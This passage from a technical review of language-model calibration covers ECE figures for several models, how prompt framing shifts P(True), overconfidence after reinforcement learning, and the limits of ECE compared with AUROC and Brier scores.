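|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.027 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.021 | 0.655 |

The paper describes scoring all four options of each question, but the letter figures seem to cover only the chosen answer. Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time. If it had given every answer it chose a probability of 100%, its ECE would be 0.42 for the chosen answers and about 0.21 over all four options.

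For P(True), the researchers asked about each option in turn, so three in four proposed answers were wrong. A model that assigned every answer a 100% probability of being true would have an ECE of 0.75, and Gemma's ECE was close to that.

Calibration depends partly on whose answer the model appears to be judging. When the prompt placed the proposed answer in the assistant's turn rather than the user's, P(True) was 0.158 higher on average and the ECE was 0.098 higher. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as if the user had given it, which only requires changing the prompt. This is another case in which the prompt around a yes/no question affects the model's confidence even though the facts are the same.

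Müller and colleagues argue that many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one label regardless of the question, so the probabilities vary too little for a correction to help. In their tests on long scientific answers, P(True) was often close to 1 and had no meaningful relation to whether the answer was correct.

The two studies looked at different things, although this result seems to contradict Plaut and colleagues. Müller and colleagues judged mainly by calibration plots, where 0.99 and 0.9999 fall into the same bin. The corresponding margins are 4.6 and 9.2, and such differences may still separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing that the ranking has been lost therefore requires an AUROC computed from the margins before any rounding, not just a high probability on every question.

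There are theoretical reasons to expect this pattern. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) derives calibration from the ordinary objective of predicting text, which penalizes a model for misstating its uncertainty. Reinforcement learning has no such penalty, so the theory doesn't predict calibration afterwards, though it doesn't rule it out.

Several 2026 studies found that training on problems with checkable answers, the usual way to make reasoning models, increased overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports this for mathematics, where the models already had ECEs above 0.3 before this training. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that a common form of the training also makes models worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which adjusting the temperature cannot fix. Changing the training objective helps somewhat.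 But in *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) note that models trained with earlier methods of this kind were still overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of questions and lost some reasoning ability, which their own method is meant to avoid.

Calibration varies among reasoning models, though. In Müller and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss and Magistral had collapsed letter probabilities, while Qwen3 and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed about as well calibrated as base models, or better. In the better-calibrated models, the reasoning compared several options before settling on one. The results divided by company, which suggests that the training recipe made the difference, but none of the recipes was available for a controlled test.

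A finished reasoning trace pushes the answer's probability towards 0 or 1, so *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) read the probabilities of the answer letters after 95% of the reasoning on two of its datasets, and fitted a temperature on separate questions. Müller and colleagues got their best calibration by sampling ten replies and counting how many agreed. For multiple-choice tests, they had the model judge each option correct or incorrect, so this result applies directly to two-way answers.

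There is little evidence about calibration in the largest commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration figures in any of the nine recent model reports they checked, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### How far to trust an ECE

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If five of ten answers with a confidence of 0.62 are right, and eight of ten with a confidence of 0.68 are right, both groups are miscalibrated. In a single bin from 0.6 to 0.7, their average confidence is 0.65 and their accuracy is 13/20, which is also 0.65, so the gap is zero.

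The number of bins affects ECE more in some cases than in others. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins, because most values were 90, 95 or 100. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the ECE of a Llama 3 model on non-English questions stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% with 10 to 25 bins. Yes/no readouts with saturated probabilities are more like the first case. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses bins with equal numbers of answers, so that none is nearly empty. This makes the estimate steadier, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that no method can reliably estimate the true calibration error without further assumptions.

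Small samples push ECE upwards, because chance gaps count as error whichever way they go. In a bin of n answers with accuracy a, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected gap of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{\pi n}}$$

With 500 questions in 15 equal groups, n is about 33, and at an accuracy of 87% the expected gap is just under 0.05. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore get about the same ECE as Qwen does with letters, 0.050. With equal-width bins, that model's expected ECE would be lower if most answers fell into a few bins. Qwen's improvement from 0.065 and TinyLLaVA's rise from 0.061 to 0.084 are too small to interpret without confidence intervals. The increases for the two SmolVLM models are much too large to be this kind of noise.

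A model can also have a low ECE without distinguishing between individual questions. For example, a model that gives yes a probability of 0.62 on every BoolQ question has an ECE for yes of almost zero but an AUROC of 0.5. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of the same effect when a highly accurate model is uniformly confident.

A good Brier score is harder to get this way, because the score squares the gap between the probability and the outcome on each question. On a balanced test like POPE, a model that always gives 0.5 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. A model that gives 0.95 to its chosen answer and is right 85% of the time has a worse ECE, 0.10, but a much better Brier score, 0.14.
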